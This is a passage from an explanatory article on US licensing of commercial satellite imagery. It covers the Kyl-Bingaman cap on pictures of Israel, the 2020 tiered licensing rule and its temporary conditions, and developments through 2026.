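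Lobbying cannot explain the timing by itself, because DigitalGlobe had wanted 0.25 m since 1999 and had sold to the government for most of that time. The most useful comparison is the company's shortwave-infrared request, which it made at about the same time for a sensor on the same satellite, and which failed. No other company sold comparable shortwave-infrared pictures, so officials could refuse without sending customers to a competitor. Ordinary satellite pictures already faced competition from aircraft, and foreign satellites were expected soon. One pair of cases proves little, and officials may also have been warier of a less familiar sensor. Still, the comparison suggests that expected competition led the government to loosen the cap, and that its interest as a customer made it easier to persuade.

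### After 2014

The 0.25 m cap was finer than any licensed satellite could reach, so in practice it no longer limited ordinary black-and-white pictures. Planet executives Robbie Schingler and Richard Leshner wrote in SpaceNews in 2016 that senior officials had concluded that setting new limits each time resolution improved was ineffective. In late 2014 the licensing office began asking companies how they would carry out a shutter-control order. Such an order would restrict pictures only at particular times, so it would suit small satellites that take frequent pictures better than a cap could.

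The consultation ended in the autumn of 2015, when the office told companies without warning that it was imposing new restrictions on their operations, which it meant to be permanent. After the companies protested, it wrote to say that the restrictions were "held in abeyance". The office's workload was growing quickly. Schingler and Leshner count 46 licences between 2010 and 2015, compared with 20 between 1996 and 2010. At the 2016 conference Douglas Loverro, the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for space policy, said that regulators had traditionally approached commercial space with "a presumption of guilt", giving more weight to the risks of an activity than to its benefits. The 0.25 m cap remained until 2020, when Commerce replaced standing caps with a test based on what foreign suppliers sell.

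## What does the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment restrict?

The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, a 1996 law, bars licensed American companies from releasing images of Israel more detailed than those sold by other commercial sources. The limit was 2 m from 1998 to 2020, even while Commerce let the same companies sell 0.5 m and later 0.25 m images of almost everywhere else. It has been 0.4 m since July 2020. Commerce had to keep this cap when it gave up its other standing caps in 2020.

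The amendment, section 1064 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1997, is titled *Prohibition on Collection and Release of Detailed Satellite Imagery Relating to Israel*. Part (a) lets a federal department license a private party to collect or distribute satellite images of Israel "only if such imagery is no more detailed or precise" than images of Israel "available from commercial sources". Part (b) applies the same limit when the government declassifies its own images. The section does not set a numerical limit, define Israel or give a timetable for reviewing the restriction.

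### Why Congress passed it

Israel's supporters in Congress feared that Arab governments would get detailed pictures of Israel from American companies. *Higher resolution satellite imagery of Israel and Palestine*, a 2018 study by the Oxford archaeologists Zerbini and Fradley, traces the dispute to 1992, when the United Arab Emirates applied to buy an imaging satellite from the American firm Litton/Itek. The State Department refused, reportedly in part because of Israeli pressure. In 1994 another American company, Eyeglass, announced a ground station in Riyadh that would have given the Saudi authorities detailed pictures of the whole Middle East. After months of Israeli lobbying, Bingaman in the Senate and Kyl, then in the House, led colleagues in writing to the Commerce Secretary about the danger. Eyeglass promised in May 1995 that its satellites would not cover Israel.

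President Clinton had ordered the release of more than 860,000 spy-satellite photographs taken between 1960 and 1972. On 25 June 1996 Yediot Aharonot, Israel's most-read newspaper, printed a 1971 photograph of the Dimona nuclear reactor on its front page. Kyl introduced his amendment in the Senate the next day and presented it as a response to the declassification. Aviation Week's *Senate provision stops sale of high resolution imagery of Israel* reports that the Senate passed it by voice vote. Israeli officials had reportedly been asking the White House for a 3 m resolution limit on commercial pictures.

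The Senate's version would have prohibited the sale of spy-quality pictures of Israel on the world market. Aviation Week's *Conferees water down provision on sale of spy-quality imagery* reported that House and Senate negotiators weakened it. The final law only stops American companies from being the first to sell sharp pictures of Israel, and does not try to keep such pictures off the market.

### Who must obey it

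Section 1064 instructs federal departments, so it applies to companies through their licences. eCFR's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the government's online text of the regulations, contains the condition in force in August 2026. Every licence includes this condition, whatever the satellite's tier under the 2020 rule, so it applies even to a company whose pictures are no better than those sold abroad. It also covers processed data and any product derived from the satellite, so a company cannot avoid the cap by selling a sharp map instead of a sharp photograph.

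Brothers (2020), an analyst in the licensing office, called the limit "instrument agnostic" in the presentation *Kyl-Bingaman Update*, so it covers synthetic aperture radar as well as ordinary cameras. Commerce applies it to archived pictures as well as new ones. The 2006 licensing rules also required a company to submit, a year before launch, a plan for restricting its pictures of Israel, and then to report every quarter the estimated GSD of all the pictures of Israel it collected and distributed.

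The amendment does not cover foreign satellite companies. It also does not cover American companies that resell foreign images, because reselling needs no licence. A reseller in Virginia may sell a French image of Tel Aviv in full detail while an American satellite company must blur its own image of the same street.

### How the cap changes

The cap equals the finest GSD that Commerce has found to be "readily and consistently available" for Israel from commercial sources outside the United States. In practice the procedure runs like this:

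1. Commerce finds out which companies outside the United States sell satellite pictures of Israel, and how detailed the pictures are.
2. It sets aside pictures that an ordinary buyer could not get readily and consistently.
3. It publishes the finest remaining GSD in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette.
4. Every licensee must keep to that figure until Commerce publishes another.

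The law would allow the cap on images of Israel to match the finest ground sample distance (GSD) that foreign companies readily sell today. But the actual cap is the finest GSD that Commerce found them readily selling at its last published review, so it stays the same when foreign satellites improve.

The restriction depends largely on what officials count as available. In NOAA's *Licensing of Private Land Remote-Sensing Space Systems* (2006), the rule that governed licences until 2020, officials read "commercial sources" to mean sources outside the United States, although the law does not say this. They borrowed the idea from export controls, under which a foreign product counts as available only if buyers can get enough of it to make the American control ineffective. In the Commerce Department's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), officials added that the source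 must be commercial. Pictures that a foreign government gives away therefore do not count for Israel, though they do count when Commerce assigns a satellite to a tier. In its 2018 and 2020 reviews, the licensing office also excluded pictures from any country whose government limits the resolution that its companies may sell. Nobody has said how many sellers there must be, or how much of Israel's territory their pictures must cover, for imagery to be "readily" available.

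### The findings of 1996 and 1998

NOAA first accepted a cap of 1 m in November 1996 because it considered Russian film with a resolution of 2 m equal in quality to a 1 m digital picture. In July 1998 the State and Commerce departments decided that 1 m pictures were not readily and reliably available. They tightened the cap to 2 m and barred American companies from collecting or selling 1 m pictures of Israel. Ikonos was not yet in orbit, so the tighter cap applied to it from the start.

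A June 2000 State Department memo, which Zerbini and Fradley quote, also applied the 2 m limit to film from KH-7, a 1960s spy satellite whose best pictures had a resolution of 0.6 m. At least a hundred KH-7 photographs of Israel were still secret when Zerbini and Fradley wrote, half a century after the satellite took them.

In the explanation published with its 2006 rule, NOAA promised to review foreign satellite images of Israel every year, or more often if needed, and to publish its findings in the Federal Register. Zerbini and Fradley searched for these findings but found only a brief mention, in the 2007 minutes of the licensing office's advisory committee, of a review that had changed nothing.

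### What Zerbini and Fradley found on sale

The two archaeologists worked on a project that uses satellite images to record ancient sites across the Middle East and North Africa. The 2 m images of the Palestinian territories were too coarse for this work, so in early 2017 they looked up which foreign satellites had taken finer ones, how much of the area each had covered, and whether they could buy the images. For each camera, the table lists the GSD of the images it collects and the finer GSD that sellers advertise after resampling them.

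| Satellites and country | Launched | GSD collected | GSD advertised | Coverage by 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pléiades, France | 2011 and 2012 | 0.7 m | 0.5 m | All of Israel and the Palestinian territories |
| Kompsat-3, South Korea | 2012 | 0.7 m | 0.5 m | All of both |
| Deimos-2, Spain | 2014 | 1 m | 0.75 m | 26% of Israel, 44% of the West Bank |
| Kompsat-3A, South Korea | 2015 | 0.55 m | 0.4 m | 6% of Israel, 16% of the Palestinian territories |
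| TripleSat, Britain and China | 2015 | 1 m | 0.8 m | Nearly all of both |

They then asked two American sellers for images of the area. One refused to sell them Pléiades images, then agreed after further, unspecified checks. The other insisted that it could not sell Pléiades images of Israel or Palestine finer than 2 m, but in the same exchange offered them sharper Kompsat-3A images of the same area. The law did not apply to either seller, so neither had to refuse.

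French pictures of Israel at 0.7 m were on sale from 2012, and Commerce changed the cap in July 2020, eight years later. During that time, a French picture had about eight pixels for every one in the picture an American company could sell. The lag may have been longer, since foreign satellites could take pictures finer than 2 m well before 2012. But the legal test concerns pictures of Israel that anyone can readily buy, and Zerbini and Fradley documented those only from 2012.

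### Why the lag lasted eight years

The amendment forbids Commerce to license sharper images of Israel than others sell, but does not require it to allow equally sharp ones, so the last resolution limit stays in force if officials do nothing. NOAA had promised yearly reviews, and Zerbini and Fradley suggest that it lacked the money and staff to carry them out as the number of licensed satellites grew.

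The companies could have pressed for a review, as DigitalGlobe did for the worldwide cap. Zerbini and Fradley think the companies saw little to gain from one small region and did not want to annoy the administration that licensed them. Foreign sellers benefited from the regional cap, so they had no reason to complain.

The pressure came instead from the archaeologists, who emailed the regulators in March 2017 and got no reply, Fradley (2020) recalls in *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant*. That August the licensing office told its advisory committee that it knew of foreign images finer than 2 m and would start a review. The review took more than a year, though Fradley notes that he and Zerbini had gathered their evidence in two weeks. In October 2018 the office announced that such images were not readily available and kept the cap at 2 m.

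The office did not publish its method. Al-Shabaka's *The US Law Restricting Satellite Imagery of Palestine-Israel*, a commentary from a Palestinian policy network, argues that the review was circular. The office's staff seem to have tried to buy imagery as American customers and been blocked by the restriction itself. This is partly guesswork, but it fits what happened to Zerbini and Fradley. If American sellers wrongly believed that the law covered foreign imagery, they would have turned away the officials too, and the imagery would have looked unavailable.

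Brothers gave a different explanation when she presented the next review in June 2020. According to SpaceNews, she said that foreign operators, often working through resellers, had opened up markets that were hard to buy from a few years earlier. That may explain part of the change, but Zerbini and Fradley had found complete coverage on sale in 2017, so it seems unlikely that the market changed as much between the two reviews as the findings did.

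### The 2020 change

Brothers counted 12 companies in eight foreign countries that operated satellites with a resolution finer than 2 m and sold the images. The office contacted 16 operators and resellers. Five said they sold images of Israel at that resolution, seven said they did not, and four gave an unclear answer or none. The office received 12 free sample images and had each one independently analyzed twice. The samples ranged in resolution from 4 m to 0.4 m, and the measured resolution was on average within 6 cm of the advertised resolution.

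On 21 July 2020 the Commerce Department (2020) published the new resolution limit of 0.4 m. Five sellers out of 16 had been enough to show that imagery at 0.4 m was readily available. Officials had also found a few current or upcoming foreign sources of finer imagery, but did not consider it readily available.

The finest sample was a "pansharpened" picture, which combines a detailed black-and-white image with a coarser colour one. Brothers did not name the seller, but 0.4 m is the advertised figure for Kompsat-3A, whose camera collects at 0.55 m. If the sample came from that satellite, Commerce based the cap on a picture processed to 0.4 m from coarser data. An American satellite that collects at 0.4 m records nearly twice as many pixels over the same ground, so American companies may have gained a small lead in real detail from a law meant to prevent one.

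WorldView-3's camera has a GSD of 0.31 m. A copy of one of its pictures of Israel has 2.4 percent as many pixels as the original at 2 m, and 60 percent as many at 0.4 m. A car that fills two pixels at 2 m fills about 50 at 0.4 m.

### What the 2 m cap cost

Archaeologists could still see new buildings and spreading farmland at 2 m, but looters' pits show up only in images finer than a metre. Zerbini and Fradley compare two images of one site in the Palestinian territories from 2013. No pits are visible in the American image, taken in August and blurred for sale, but the French one, taken in November, shows round pits probably dug by looters seeking goods for the antiquities market. The project could inspect sites in Jordan at about 0.5 m, but it had only coarse images of Jericho, 35 km from one of those sites.

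Most people encountered the cap through free online maps. Google Earth's images of Israel initially had a resolution of 10 to 20 m, which improved to about 2 m in October 2007, when 0.5 m was becoming normal in the surrounding countries. Google also blurred French images of Israel, which the amendment did not cover, but it left a strip about 1.5 km wide unblurred along part of the Lebanese border and another about 800 m wide beside the West Bank. University of Oxford's *Scientists call for ‘open skies’ imagery over Israel and Palestine* (2018) describes the sharp areas as "quiet resistance" to the American rule. Careless editing could also explain them, although the blur in images added in 2016 followed the borders with Jordan and Egypt exactly.

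Human-rights researchers had the same trouble. Zerbini and Fradley think the amendment is the most likely reason Human Rights Watch could not use detailed satellite images of Gaza in its reports around 2011. Al-Shabaka adds that the cap made it harder to monitor home demolitions and the growth of Israeli settlements.

By the time of the Gaza war in October 2023, the 0.4 m cap restricted reporting much less. Jeffrey Lewis, a Middlebury Institute researcher who works with satellite images, said in NPR's *The U.S. has special rules for satellites over one country* that detailed images of Gaza were practically as available as before the war. Maxar, the American company that then owned WorldView-3, released pictures of ruined neighbourhoods in northern Gaza that month. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists told NPR that there was no longer "a huge difference" between what he could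 see of the United States and of Israel.

News coverage still had fewer satellite pictures than in the weeks before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to Payload's *Limits on Collecting Satellite Imagery Over Israel Continue*. Joe Morrison of Umbra, an American radar-satellite company, told Payload this was because companies cannot predict the consequences of releasing pictures of active fighting, and older pictures are safer. His explanation has little to do with resolution. Planet also chose to delay its sharpest images of Gaza.

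### Does it cover the occupied territories?

The amendment refers to "Israel", and the licence condition refers to "the State of Israel". Neither mentions the West Bank, Gaza or the Golan Heights, which Israel captured in 1967, and Commerce did not define a boundary when it published the 2020 finding. Read literally, the amendment would not stop American companies from selling high-resolution images of all three.

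In practice, companies blurred the Palestinian territories too. Zerbini and Fradley say this was because no American government had recognised a Palestinian state, so officials treated the territories as part of the area to protect. Google blurred a smaller area, at least in French images. It showed about 175 square kilometres of the West Bank and much of the Golan in full detail while blurring the Israeli land beside them. Google was free to show French images of Israel in full detail as well, so its choice shows how it understood the borders but does not settle what the law requires of a licensed company.

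Whether the law covers Gaza itself matters less than it seems, because Gaza is so narrow that many satellite pictures of it will include some Israeli land. Morrison told Payload that Umbra applies the cap to a whole picture of Gaza, Lebanon or Egypt if even a corner of it includes Israel. He listed Gaza among the places outside Israel, which suggests that Umbra does not read the law as covering it, but he saw "absolutely no upside" in testing the limits. Fradley says the restriction also reached border areas of Egypt, Jordan, Syria and Lebanon at times.

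### Should one country have its own cap?

Israel, which is small and within range of its enemies' rockets, defends the cap as protection against targeting. Israel Hayom's *High-res satellite images could help Hezbollah, Hamas target Israel* (2020) reported a warning from an Israeli Defence Ministry official, after the 2020 change, that armed groups could use sharper pictures to pinpoint military and civilian sites. Amnon Harari, who headed Israel's space programmes, said the country would "always prefer to be photographed at the lowest resolution possible".

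Critics object first that the law favours Israel. Korda pointed out to NPR that American law gives no such protection to American territory, and KeepTrack, a satellite-tracking site, calls the amendment the only country-specific limit on satellite images in US law. Many other governments would like their bases blurred. Al-Shabaka calls the law censorship and says it costs American companies sales. It also says that Israel publishes detailed pictures of the territory it controls for free, and the University of Oxford reports that Israel's mapping agency put good pictures of the country online.

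The protection the cap gives depends on who else sells satellite images. Brothers told the advisory committee that the cap had been effective while most of the satellites were under American licence, which was roughly true until 2012. After that, a group with money could buy sharper pictures from France or South Korea, and NPR notes that Hamas could also use satellites launched by Iran. The cap could still hinder a group that relied on free maps, like the militants in Yemen who used Google Earth in 2006, though Israel's own free pictures weaken that argument. From 2012 to 2020, the cap most clearly hindered researchers and American sellers.

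### The cap in 2026

The cap still appears to be 0.4 m. The condition in force in August 2026 refers to the latest figure in the Federal Register, and no finding after July 2020 has been found. KeepTrack's timeline, which runs into 2026, also lists the move to 0.4 m as the last change. According to Morrison, by October 2023 Israel was the only place for which NOAA still limited resolution.

The French Pléiades Neo satellites, launched from 2021, take pictures at 0.3 m, which is sharper than the 0.4 m cap for Israel. An American company with a 0.3 m camera must discard 44 percent of its pixels over Israel, but may sell all of them almost anywhere else. The licensing office tracks foreign satellites and sorts licences into tiers using a comparison set out in NOAA (2023), but that comparison does not change the cap for Israel. To change the cap, Commerce would have to find that buyers can readily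 get 0.3 m pictures of Israel itself, and publish that finding. If Airbus, which sells the Pléiades Neo pictures, offers them for Israel on ordinary terms, the cap may already be up to five years out of date. Morrison said in 2023 that a published 0.3 m foreign picture of Israel would give American companies grounds to ask NOAA for a new cap.

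## How does the 2020 rule decide which satellites may be restricted?

In May 2020, Commerce replaced its standing caps with a new licensing rule (15 CFR Part 960). The rule puts special restrictions on a satellite only if buyers cannot get equivalent data from a supplier outside US licensing. A year earlier, Commerce had proposed sorting satellites by how dangerous they were.

### The 2019 draft

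President Trump ordered a review of the licensing rules in May 2018. The Commerce Department published a draft on 14 May 2019 that divided satellites into low-risk and high-risk groups. A low-risk satellite had to meet ten criteria. It could carry only an ordinary camera, with a GSD no finer than 15 m in black and white or 30 m in colour. It could not photograph the same point more than once in 24 hours, take video, or fly in a fleet of more than three. Its owner could have no foreign shareholders and could not plan to release pictures to the public within 12 hours of taking them.

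Officials took the two resolution limits from Landsat, reasoning that a private satellite no better than a public one posed little risk. The 10 m pictures that SPOT began selling in 1986 would have been too sharp to qualify as low-risk. Commerce estimated that about 40 percent of existing licensees would count as low-risk, but those were mainly educational institutions. Most companies would have been classed as high-risk, with standing limits on radar, night-time and shortwave-infrared pictures.

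The draft did improve on the 2006 rules in some ways. Agencies had been settling licence conditions in private, so new applicants could not know them in advance. The draft published the standard conditions for public comment. It also cut the estimated paperwork from 110 hours to 48. Commerce rejected a stricter option that would have given Defense, State and the Director of National Intelligence a larger role. It accepted that this option would address security concerns more completely, but judged the delay and uncertainty too great a burden on companies.

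### Why the final rule was different

Commerce received 27 comments on the draft. Most commenters liked the idea of two categories but objected to how Commerce had sorted satellites into them. They said that almost every commercial satellite would count as high-risk, and that writing the limits into a regulation would make them permanent. Many thought the draft was so rigid that it could set the industry back "perhaps even by decades", according to Commerce's summary.

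Several commenters and Commerce's own advisory committee proposed asking instead whether equivalent data were already on sale. PDD-23 had used a loose version of this test in 1994, and Commerce was already applying a stricter one to pictures of Israel. Some commenters suggested keeping the two risk classes and raising the thresholds, but officials rejected that because they would have needed a new rulemaking each time foreign satellites improved.

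Commerce justified the change with figures on foreign competition. It counted roughly 29 foreign systems in 2006 and estimated that more than 250 had since begun operating or reached the planning stage. The second figure overstates the competition because planned satellites are often never launched. Still, by 2020 more than 40 other countries had imaging satellites of some kind.

Commerce's best example was radar. American licences barred pictures finer than 0.5 m, while some foreign companies sold them at 0.24 m. If Commerce loosened the limit to 0.24 m, American companies could catch up, but foreign ones would still be free to offer finer pictures. Officials wrote that under such a policy American industry was "guaranteed to be no better than tied for first place".

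The administration also wanted satellite companies to base themselves in the United States, which would keep them under American law. The final rule still took "a year of interagency wrangling", according to the defence news site Breaking Defense in *Commerce slashes restrictions on remote sensing sats* (2020). Commerce published it on 20 May 2020, and it took effect on 20 July.

| | May 2019 draft | May 2020 rule |
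| --- | --- | --- |
| Basis for sorting satellites | Risk to national security | Whether others already offer equivalent data |
| Classes | Low-risk and high-risk | Tiers 1, 2 and 3 |
| Time to decide | 60 days, or 90 for high-risk systems | 60 days |
| Limits on radar, night-time and shortwave-infrared pictures | Standing limits for high-risk systems | None, apart from temporary conditions in Tier 3 |
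| New conditions after the licence is issued | Possible for high-risk systems | Only if the company asks to change its licence |
| How the classes keep up with foreign satellites | A new rulemaking, considered at least every two years | Commerce moves a satellite to a lower tier by letter |

### From application to tier

An application goes through these steps:

1. Within seven days, Commerce tells the company whether the application is complete, after consulting Defense and State.
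2. Within another seven days, Commerce assigns the satellite to a tier.
3. If the satellite is in Tier 3, Defense and State have 21 days from Commerce's notice to propose temporary conditions.
4. Within 60 days of declaring the application complete, Commerce grants or refuses the licence.

If Commerce misses the last deadline, the company may ask for its licence, and Commerce must then decide within three days unless both sides agree to wait. Commerce must presume that an applicant will obey the law, and can refuse a licence only if it has specific, credible evidence that the applicant won't. It cannot refuse on the grounds that the satellite is too capable or that its pictures would endanger national security. National security dangers can affect only the licence's conditions, which depend on the satellite's tier.

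| Tier | Who already offers equivalent data | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tier 1 | Suppliers outside US licensing | Nine standard conditions, including the cap on pictures of Israel |
| Tier 2 | US licensees only | The same nine, plus obeying limited-operations directives (formal shutter-control orders) and getting the owner's consent before taking a detailed picture of another satellite |
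| Tier 3 | Nobody | Everything in Tier 2, plus any temporary conditions |

Commerce called the choice of tier a "quintessentially commercial question", suited to a department that deals with trade. But if Defense or State disagrees with a tier, an official at assistant secretary level or above may ask Commerce to reconsider, and may raise security concerns that the availability test leaves out. The dispute can then go to an interagency committee set up under a 2017 memorandum. A company that objects to its tier has 21 days to appeal to Commerce and must show that the decision was arbitrary, unlawful or clearly mistaken about the facts.

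Commerce cannot raise a satellite's tier number unless the owner asks to change the licence. When a foreign company starts selling equivalent data, Commerce may move an American satellite from Tier 2 to Tier 1. If that foreign company later goes out of business, the satellite stays in Tier 1.

### What counts as equivalent

The Commerce Department defines data as "available" if they are "readily and consistently obtainable" by someone other than the US government or a foreign government. This includes pictures that a foreign government gives to the public, such as those from Europe's Sentinel satellites. Two sets of data are "substantially the same" if one is "a market substitute" for the other. Officials compare their resolution, the wavelengths recorded, how often and at what time of day the satellites pass, and any restrictions that a foreign government puts on sales.

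A foreign satellite can therefore take excellent pictures without counting in the comparison. India's Cartosat-3 takes black-and-white pictures at 0.25 m, sharper than those of any foreign satellite listed in NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering* (2021). The licensing office left it out because access to its data was "very constrained". The sharpest foreign pictures that did count were Kompsat-3A's, listed at 0.4 m, the processed figure that sellers advertise. The comparison is supposed to use data as the satellite delivers them, with only basic corrections, so using the processed figure favored American companies.

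The Commerce Department judges an American satellite by what it can do. It compares a camera that can take 1 m pictures with other 1 m cameras, even if the company plans to sell only 5 m pictures.

The weak point of the test is the phrase "market substitute". Commerce deliberately asked whether a customer would accept one set of data in place of another, not whether the two posed the same danger. A mining company may not care whether a picture of its site arrives today or tomorrow, but an army that has just moved its launchers cares how soon a picture of them is available. The list of factors includes revisit time, which reduces the problem, but officials still have to decide how much weight to give it.

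### Temporary conditions

Defense or State proposes a temporary condition, which can last at most a year. The year starts when the company first delivers data good enough for the government to judge the satellite, or when Defense or State gets comparable data elsewhere, if that happens sooner. The time between licensing and launch therefore doesn't count toward the year.

Commerce then tries to write the least restrictive condition that would work, and considers whether:

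1. the risk is specific and compelling;
2. the condition would be effective against it;
3. the condition covers only data that nobody else offers;
4. the government cannot currently reduce the risk without the condition;
5. the government cannot deal with the risk by some less restrictive means;
6. the company could reduce the risk by acting differently.

The next paragraph of the rule leaves Commerce little room to use this list to question a proposed condition. When Commerce considers the six points, it "shall accept as final" whatever Defense or State determined when it proposed the condition. If the condition is also consistent with the law, Commerce must put it in the licence. Commerce can still object and send the dispute up through the interagency procedure, and it can consult the company about alternatives. But it cannot simply conclude that the risk is exaggerated and leave the condition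 out. The statute already divides authority this way.

Companies may appeal on the grounds that Commerce skipped a step or ignored one of the six points, but not on the grounds that the military reasoning is wrong.

The time limit is a stronger constraint. Ninety days before a condition expires, Commerce notifies Defense and State, and either department then has 30 days to ask for an extension. The department asking must show that the six points still justify the condition, and the company must have 60 days' warning. Commerce can grant two extensions of a year each. After that, only the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State can ask, and neither may delegate the request. The rule doesn't limit the number of these requests, so a condition could in principle last as long as the satellite.

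The most important feature of a temporary condition is that, unlike the cap on pictures of Israel, it expires if officials do nothing. To keep one in place beyond three years, someone has to persuade a Cabinet secretary to spend time on one company's satellite.

### A radar satellite passes through the tiers

An invented example shows how the parts fit together. Suppose an American company applies in September 2021 to fly a SAR satellite. The licensing office compares radars by information density, the amount of information they collect per square metre of ground, measured in bits:

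C = β × log(1 + SNR)

Here β is the radar's bandwidth per unit of ground area, and SNR is the strength of the returning signal relative to the noise. Doubling β doubles the score, while each further increase in SNR adds less than the last. The office treats two scores as comparable if they are within 25 percent of each other.

The invented satellite scores 120. In 2021 the highest-scoring foreign radar in the same waveband (the X-band) was Italy's newest COSMO-SkyMed satellite, at 51, while radar from the Finnish company ICEYE scored 23. By mid-2023, ICEYE had released a sharper product that scored 115, according to NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering* (2023). Part of the rise may come from a change in the calculation, because in 2021 the office assumed that every radar had the same resolution along the satellite's path.

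Suppose also that the only other American radars this good have temporary conditions that forbid the sale of such data. Because nobody can buy those data, they do not count as "available", and the new satellite therefore starts in Tier 3.

| Date | What happens | Tier | Restrictions on the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2021 | The best foreign score is 51 | 3 | Defense asks for a condition that bars sales of data scoring above 60 |
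| January 2022 | The satellite delivers its first usable data | 3 | The condition now has a year to run |
| January 2023 | Nobody asks for an extension, and the company starts selling at full detail | 2 | It must obey shutter-control orders |
| July 2023 | ICEYE sells data scoring 115, within 25 percent of 120 | 1 | Standard conditions only |
| 2024 | ICEYE stops selling the product | 1 | Standard conditions only |
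| 2025 | The company asks to add a radar scoring 300 | 3, if it goes ahead | New temporary conditions are possible, and the company may withdraw its request |

If Defense had won an extension in January 2023, ICEYE's new product could still have ended the condition that July, because temporary conditions no longer apply to a satellite once it moves to Tier 1. In a real case, officials would also compare how often each company's satellites pass over a location, and they would have no deadline for moving a satellite to a lower tier.

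### Limits on frequent pictures

The most capable American satellites were still restricted when the rule took effect. Commerce replaced every existing licence in July 2020, and some of the new licences carried temporary conditions from the start. By September 2021 there were 61 licences in Tier 1, 6 in Tier 2 and 24 in Tier 3.

Late that year Commerce began to apply new conditions to satellite fleets that could photograph a place more often than their foreign competitors could. Defense and intelligence officials had asked for them because they feared that frequent, detailed pictures would reveal troop movements or changes in activity at secret sites. The conditions, whose text Breaking Defense obtained, applied only to places on the Persistent Imaging Location List. The list is not public, but industry sources said it usually held 60 to 70 places around the world.

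At those places, a company could not take pictures more often than the foreign benchmark unless it gave the exact location and times 48 hours ahead. It could then take pictures for up to 25 minutes in an hour, in no more than three hours out of any 48, for a total of 75 minutes in two days, or less than 3 percent of the time.

The rule bars Commerce from adding conditions to a licence once it is issued, unless the company asks for a change. But this condition referred to "the most recent version" of the location list and to the most recent benchmark, so NOAA could add a place to the list without amending the licence.

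Several industry officials were angry. One told Breaking Defense that the restriction was worse than what came before. Another pointed out that NOAA had set itself no deadline for answering a company's notice, in a business that depends on speed. Another official thought the tiers improved on the old system, in which a company could wait more than a year to learn its conditions, but still expected the United States to end up second in frequent imaging because foreign companies moved faster than the government could adjust its limits. A former government official replied that the conditions were not "egregious" and that the process was working as Commerce had designed it.

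The benchmark moved quickly. For the sharpest black-and-white pictures, the foreign average went from one pass about every 65 hours in September 2021 to one about every 24 hours, at a finer resolution, in the NOAA list for the end of 2022. If companies received the same figures that NOAA published, an American fleet could photograph a listed site without notice nearly three times as often as it could 15 months earlier. The 2023 edition dropped revisit times and the figures for the best American satellites, so outsiders can no longer track these changes from the published list.

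### What expired in July 2023

The first temporary conditions reached their three-year limit on 19 July 2023. On 7 August, NOAA announced that it had removed 39 of them (Office of Space Commerce, *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses*, 2023). All conditions on X-band radar ended, as did some limits on frequent imaging and on imaging other satellites. Certain kinds of imaging that had been restricted worldwide were now restricted over "less than 1%" of the Earth's surface.

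One percent of the Earth's surface is about 5 million square kilometres, which is larger than India. The 60 to 70 places on the 2021 list would fit into that area many times over. The change was large for companies that sell pictures of farms, ports and cities, but the remaining limit could still cover every site the Pentagon most wants to hide.

The radar conditions are the best evidence that the time limit works. A test based only on foreign supply would have allowed conditions on the best American radars to continue, because the top one in the 2021 list scored 1,619, more than 30 times the best foreign score, and even ICEYE's later product scored far lower. The conditions ended because three years had passed and the Secretary of Defense did not ask for an extension. A Commerce official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the department had not made "a compelling case" for keeping them.

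The same history suggests that the six tests had little effect. Some conditions lasted the full three years and ended when a further extension would have needed a Secretary's personal request. If Commerce could have weighed the Pentagon's reasons itself, some of them would probably have ended after one or two years.

The Secretary of Defense did ask for a small number of conditions to stay, and he must renew that request every year. NOAA did not say which conditions these were or which companies they bound. Temporary conditions are written for individual companies, and the licensing office did not publish a detailed list of what it had removed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the most valuable American capability is still restricted. For example, Commerce abolished DigitalGlobe's standing limit on shortwave-infrared pictures in 2020, but in 2021 the best foreign pictures of that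 kind on NOAA's list had a resolution of 20 m, against 3 m for the best American ones. Officials could have replaced the standing limit with a temporary one, and the public record does not show whether they did.

### Changes since 2023

Commerce does not appear to have announced a second round of removals, or any new class of conditions, since August 2023. The rule's tiers, tests and time limits were unchanged and still in force in August 2026.

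The office that applies the rule has changed more. It cut the average time to issue a licence from 48 days in 2020 to 14 in 2023. The Office of Space Commerce's *Commercial Remote Sensing Regulatory Affairs Briefing to ACES* (2024) reports 11 new licences in the first nine months of that year, 10 of them within the 60-day limit. Companies usually consult the office informally before they apply, and they complained that the length of these talks was unpredictable. The official figures leave this time out because the 60 days do not start until Commerce has declared the application complete.

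In February 2025 mass firings at NOAA left the licensing office with no senior staff. Breaking Defense's *Firings sap NOAA office responsible for licensing remote sensing satellite firms* (2025) reported that licence holders received an email saying NOAA's lawyers would handle their correspondence for the time being. Its sources described the result as essentially a shutdown. The office later resumed at least some of its work, and by June 2026 it was taking applications under the same rule, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *CRSRA Application Guide* (2026).

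A short-staffed licensing office affects some companies more than others. An applicant can demand an answer after 60 days, and a temporary condition lapses unless someone extends it. But a company whose foreign competitors have caught up must wait for officials to notice and move its satellite to a lower tier, and the rule sets no deadline for that. The Office of Space Commerce, which runs the licensing, promises in its guidance page *Tier Categorization* to update its thresholds at least quarterly, and it invites companies to send evidence of foreign data. The Satellite Industry Association, a trade group that supports the tiers, still asks in *Remote Sensing* for regular reviews so that outdated conditions do not hold companies back.

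Only one recent proposal would affect Tier 3. In August 2025, President Trump told Commerce to design a way of approving new kinds of space business that no agency clearly regulates, such as servicing satellites in orbit. The Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (March 2026) would offer companies a voluntary certificate. Ordinary imaging satellites would not be eligible, because they already have a licensing system. But if a Tier 3 satellite also does something new, Commerce could make the certificate itself a temporary condition of its license. It would then skip the separate interagency review of any concerns the certificate already covered.

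That could save a company one round of negotiation. It could also bring back some of the uncertainty that the 2020 rule removed, since Commerce would decide the certificate's requirements case by case. Swope (2026), in *Does the Space Commerce Certification Create or Reduce Red Tape?*, a CSIS analysis, warns that the scheme may add to the uncertainty it is supposed to reduce. It was still a proposal as of August 2026.

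### Who carries the risk

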